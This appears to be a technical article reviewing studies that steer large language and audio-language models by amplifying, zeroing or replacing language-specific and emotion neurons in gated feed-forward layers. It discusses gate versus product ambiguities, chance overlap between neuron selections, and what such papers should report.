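*Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Koehn and colleagues, 2026) uses scaling to study how models recognise emotions in speech. The researchers select neurons by how often their gates are open, then multiply the gate outputs by zero or $1+\alpha$. Scaling the products instead would have given identical results. Zeroing an emotion's neurons made the models worse at recognising that emotion, and amplifying them made the models better at it. The effects were largest for anger, happiness and sadness.

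*Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) modifies the intermediate SwiGLU activation, which is the product. The method suppresses neurons that several languages share and strengthens or weakens language-specific ones. Scaling the products would do this reliably, but subtracting a positive constant would suppress only neurons with positive products and strengthen those with negative ones.

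Scaling can only strengthen what a neuron is already writing, so it does little for neurons that are inactive on the current text. To make a model answer an English question in Japanese, researchers have to set the Japanese neurons to values they wouldn't have on English text, and then the choice between the gate and the product matters.

### Steering with language neurons

LLaMA-2 70B often replies in the wrong language. In the paper that introduced LAPE, Tang and colleagues also tried to fix this by raising each selected neuron's activation, which they define as its gate output, to its average for the language of the question.

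| | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| replies in the right language, before | 87% | 73% | 81% | 60% | 40% | 79% |
| replies in the right language, after | 99% | 90% | 93% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4 grade, before | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4 grade, after | 4.57 | 4.35 | 4.02 | 3.57 | 4.28 | 2.91 |

The intervention has a large effect on the choice of language and a much smaller effect on the quality of the answers, which falls slightly in Vietnamese.

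**Which value to set.** *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie et al., 2025) compares six interventions in 15 languages on small models from the Qwen, Gemma and SeaLLM families. The paper defines a neuron as the output of the activation function, so the interventions appear to set $s$ and leave $u$ free. The test gives the model an incomplete sentence in one language and compares the probabilities of the correct answer in that language and in a target language. The score is the share of sentences on which the intervention makes the target-language answer more probable relative to the other.

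The table gives the average scores for steering from Indonesian to 14 other languages. The published averages divide by 15 instead of 14, so the table's figures are slightly higher.

| Value given to the target language's neurons | Qwen 0.5B | Gemma 2B | SeaLLM 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest sentence average on text in the target language | 96% | 96% | 99% |
| median sentence average on text in the target language | 96% | 95% | 97% |
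| highest value in the current sentence | 70% | 85% | 69% |
| current value plus the highest value in the current sentence | 68% | 83% | 66% |
| zero | 44% | 45% | 44% |
| 10th percentile | 19% | 15% | 10% |

Any shift counts as a success, however small, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that the model switched languages. Success depends heavily on the source of the value. In the table, values recorded on text in the target language work almost every time, while values from the current sentence, which is in Indonesian, are much less reliable and succeed only 1% of the time for Tamil in Qwen.

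SiLU could explain the result for Tamil. If a Tamil neuron's gate is closed on every token of an Indonesian sentence, its highest gate output there is a tiny negative number, so setting the neuron to this "maximum" almost switches it off. Consistent with this, setting the Tamil neurons to zero in the same model gives a score of 0%.

The 10th percentile does even worse than zero on average. This is also consistent with gating, because a slightly negative gate output reverses the sign of the up value.

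Rahmanisa and colleagues then used the most effective value, the highest sentence average, on ordinary tasks. Strengthening the neurons for a task's own language changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points on three benchmarks. Strengthening another language's neurons lowered average accuracy by 3 to 7 points on XWinograd, a test of common-sense reasoning.

When SeaLLM 7B was prompted to translate from English without a named target language, strengthening the French neurons raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 0.3 to 25.0. When the prompt named French, the same intervention lowered the score from 30.5 to 29.1. The neurons seem to set the model's output language, which a prompt can do just as well.

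In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) asked models six simple questions in 21 languages and tried to make the models answer in a different language. They selected neurons with LAPE and added each neuron's average activation for the target language to its current value, instead of replacing that value. In some runs they also set the neurons of the question's language to zero.

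The table gives the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that are in the target language when the selection covers the 5% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores. DiffMean, a common alternative, adds the difference between a neuron's average for the target language and its average for the other languages.

| Change to the target language's neurons | Question's language left alone | Question's language at zero |
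|---|---|---|
| add the average | 43% | 55% |
| replace with the average | 33% | 43% |
| DiffMean | 37% | 51% |

Gurgurov and colleagues think addition works best because it preserves more of the model's original processing. It may also work better because it changes the activation more. If a neuron's activation is already 1 and its average is 2, adding the average gives 3, while replacing the activation with the average gives 2. A fairer comparison would make the average size of the change the same for both methods. Rahmanisa and colleagues found no advantage for addition, although they used different values.

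They describe the value they changed as the "post-activation tensor after the gated projection layer", which could mean the gate output or the product. If they changed the product, the intervention adds the same vector to the residual stream at every token, the sum of $b_i\,w_{\text{out},i}$ over the selected neurons, where $b_i$ is the average for neuron $i$. If they changed the gate output, the vector is the sum of $b_i\,u_i\,w_{\text{out},i}$, which varies from token to token.

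This ambiguity affects one of their main findings. To see which language a model falls back on, they switched off the neurons of English, French and other widely used languages one after another. Setting the neurons to zero didn't have the effect they wanted, so they used −1 in Llama 3.1 and −2.5 in Mistral Nemo. The models then answered English questions in Spanish, French or Russian and, as the researchers switched off more languages, in Arabic, Thai or Chinese.

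SiLU never goes below −0.28, so if these values are gate outputs, they are far outside the model's normal range, and they reverse the sign of each neuron's up value. If they are products of the gate output and the up value, the model can produce them, but their sign is arbitrary, so −1 reverses some neurons and could strengthen others. Neither case shows what the model does without these neurons. Setting them to zero does show this, and the result suggests that removing them isn't enough to make the model change languages. This isn't surprising for English, because LAPE finds only 61 to 151 English neurons in Llama 3.1, depending on the cutoff.

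### Does the varying up value explain the failures?

Even the best method in *Language Arithmetics* fails on 45% of attempts, and steering rarely improves task performance. One possible reason is that many of these interventions set the gate output and leave the up value free. On English text, a Japanese neuron's up value could be close to zero or have the opposite sign from its value on Japanese text. Opening the gate would then do almost nothing or push the model away from Japanese. None of the language studies here tests this hypothesis.

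*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test, on OpenVLA, a robot-control model built on Llama 2 7B. The researchers chose neurons whose output vectors favour words such as "fast" or "slow" and held their products at a constant between 2 and 20. In simulation, steering with the "fast" neurons made the robot's hand move about 28% further on average than steering with the "slow" ones.

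Häon and colleagues also tried holding the gate pre-activation constant while the up value varied, and report that this "performed similarly" in exploratory experiments. If up values often had the wrong sign, it should have performed much worse. But they give no numbers for this comparison, and they chose the neurons by their output vectors, so the result may not carry over to language neurons.

The successes are also evidence against the hypothesis. Tang and colleagues got LLaMA-2 to reply in the right language at least 90% of the time, and if they followed their own definition of activation, they did it by raising gate outputs. This would be hard to explain if the up values of language neurons often had the wrong sign. But the questions were in the same language as the desired answers, so the up values were probably closer to normal than when a model has to switch languages.

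The translation results suggest a simpler reason why performance on tasks didn't improve. If language neurons mainly determine which language the model writes in, strengthening them can't help a model that already writes in the right one. Mondal and colleagues could also be right that setting the neurons to a fixed value overwrites their contribution to the task.

A direct test of the hypothesis would use the same neurons and prompts for two interventions, one holding $s$ at its average on text in the target language and the other holding $a$ at its average on that text. Researchers would scale the interventions so that the neurons' contributions have the same average size, and record how often each neuron's up value has its usual sign on the prompts. If the hypothesis is right, holding the product should work better, mainly for neurons whose up values often change sign.

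### Comparing two readings fairly

Before running any interventions, it helps to know how much two selections differ. LLaMA-2 7B has 352,256 feed-forward neurons, so a 1% selection contains 3,523. If we choose two such sets at random, each neuron in the first has a 1% chance of being in the second, and the expected number in common is

$$\frac{3{,}523\times3{,}523}{352{,}256}\approx 35$$

The standard deviation is about 6, so anything from 24 to 47 shared neurons is consistent with chance. An overlap of 35 means the two readings agree no more than random selections would.

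This figure assumes that the selected neurons are spread evenly over the model, while language neurons tend to cluster in a few layers. If both selections fell entirely within the same four layers, with equal numbers in each, they would share about 282 neurons by chance. The general formula adds up the expected overlap in each layer:

$$\sum_{l}\frac{K_l\,K'_l}{N_l}$$

where $K_l$ and $K'_l$ are the numbers of neurons that the two methods select in layer $l$, and $N_l$ is the total number in that layer.

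Some overlaps are far larger than chance would produce. Gurgurov and colleagues' lists for Swedish and Danish in Llama 3.1 each contain roughly 400 neurons and share 290. Chance would give about one shared neuron, even if all the neurons on both lists were in the same 12 layers.

A small overlap can be misleading too. Zhao and colleagues found that their lists of emotion neurons for different languages hardly overlapped, although the neurons' scores had a weak to moderate rank correlation. When a study keeps only the top 0.5% of neurons, small differences in score can replace much of the list. Splitting the texts in half and selecting neurons from each half with the same reading shows how much overlap to expect when the lists differ only because of noise.

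A full comparison could then go as follows:

1. Record $g$ and $u$ for every neuron on the same texts. The gate output, the product and the size of the contribution all follow from these two numbers and the weights.
2. Select the same number of neurons in each layer with each reading. Rahmanisa and colleagues found that LAPE neurons steer better than neurons that are active in every sentence of a language, but the second group was much larger, so the comparison mixes specificity with number.
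3. Run the sign-flip test on each selection and repair any that change.
4. Compare the overlap between the lists with the overlap expected by chance and with the overlap between two halves of the texts.
5. Zero each list on new texts. Then zero only the neurons that one list has and the other lacks, because the shared neurons can't show which reading is better.
6. Repeat the ablation with several random sets that have the same number of neurons in each layer. Add a second control that also matches the average size of the contributions.
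7. Measure the effect on both related and unrelated inputs, such as French text and text in other languages, and report the two changes separately as well as any ratio between them.

The second control in step 6 is needed because selecting by contribution size picks neurons with large outputs, and removing them may do more damage whatever they represent. Without this control, a comparison between the gate and the product would favour the product for a reason unrelated to French.

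### What a paper should report

Most of the ambiguities in these studies would disappear if every paper stated five things:

- **The tensor it recorded.** The name of the module and whether the study read its input or its output are enough. "The output of the activation function" isn't, because some libraries combine several steps. In vLLM, a library for running language models, the activation module for GELU-gated layers applies GELU to one half of its input and multiplies the result by the other half, so its output is the product.
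- **Whether the value comes before or after SiLU.** The sign of the gate is the same either way, but averages, gradients and the effect of doubling are not.
- **The threshold.** This includes the number itself, whether it applies to one neuron or to the whole model, and how many neurons the study kept.
- **The treatment of sign.** A study that reads $u$ or $a$ should say whether it used absolute values, kept positive and negative values apart or fixed the sign by a rule.
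- **The value it set during the intervention.** The paper should say whether it replaced, added to or multiplied the old value, at which token positions, and which texts the new value came from.

Zhao and colleagues come close to this standard. They define the gate as the activation function applied to the output of gate_proj, count values above zero, keep 0.5% of neurons and give the formula for each intervention. Another researcher can therefore work out exactly what their neurons contributed to the layer's output.
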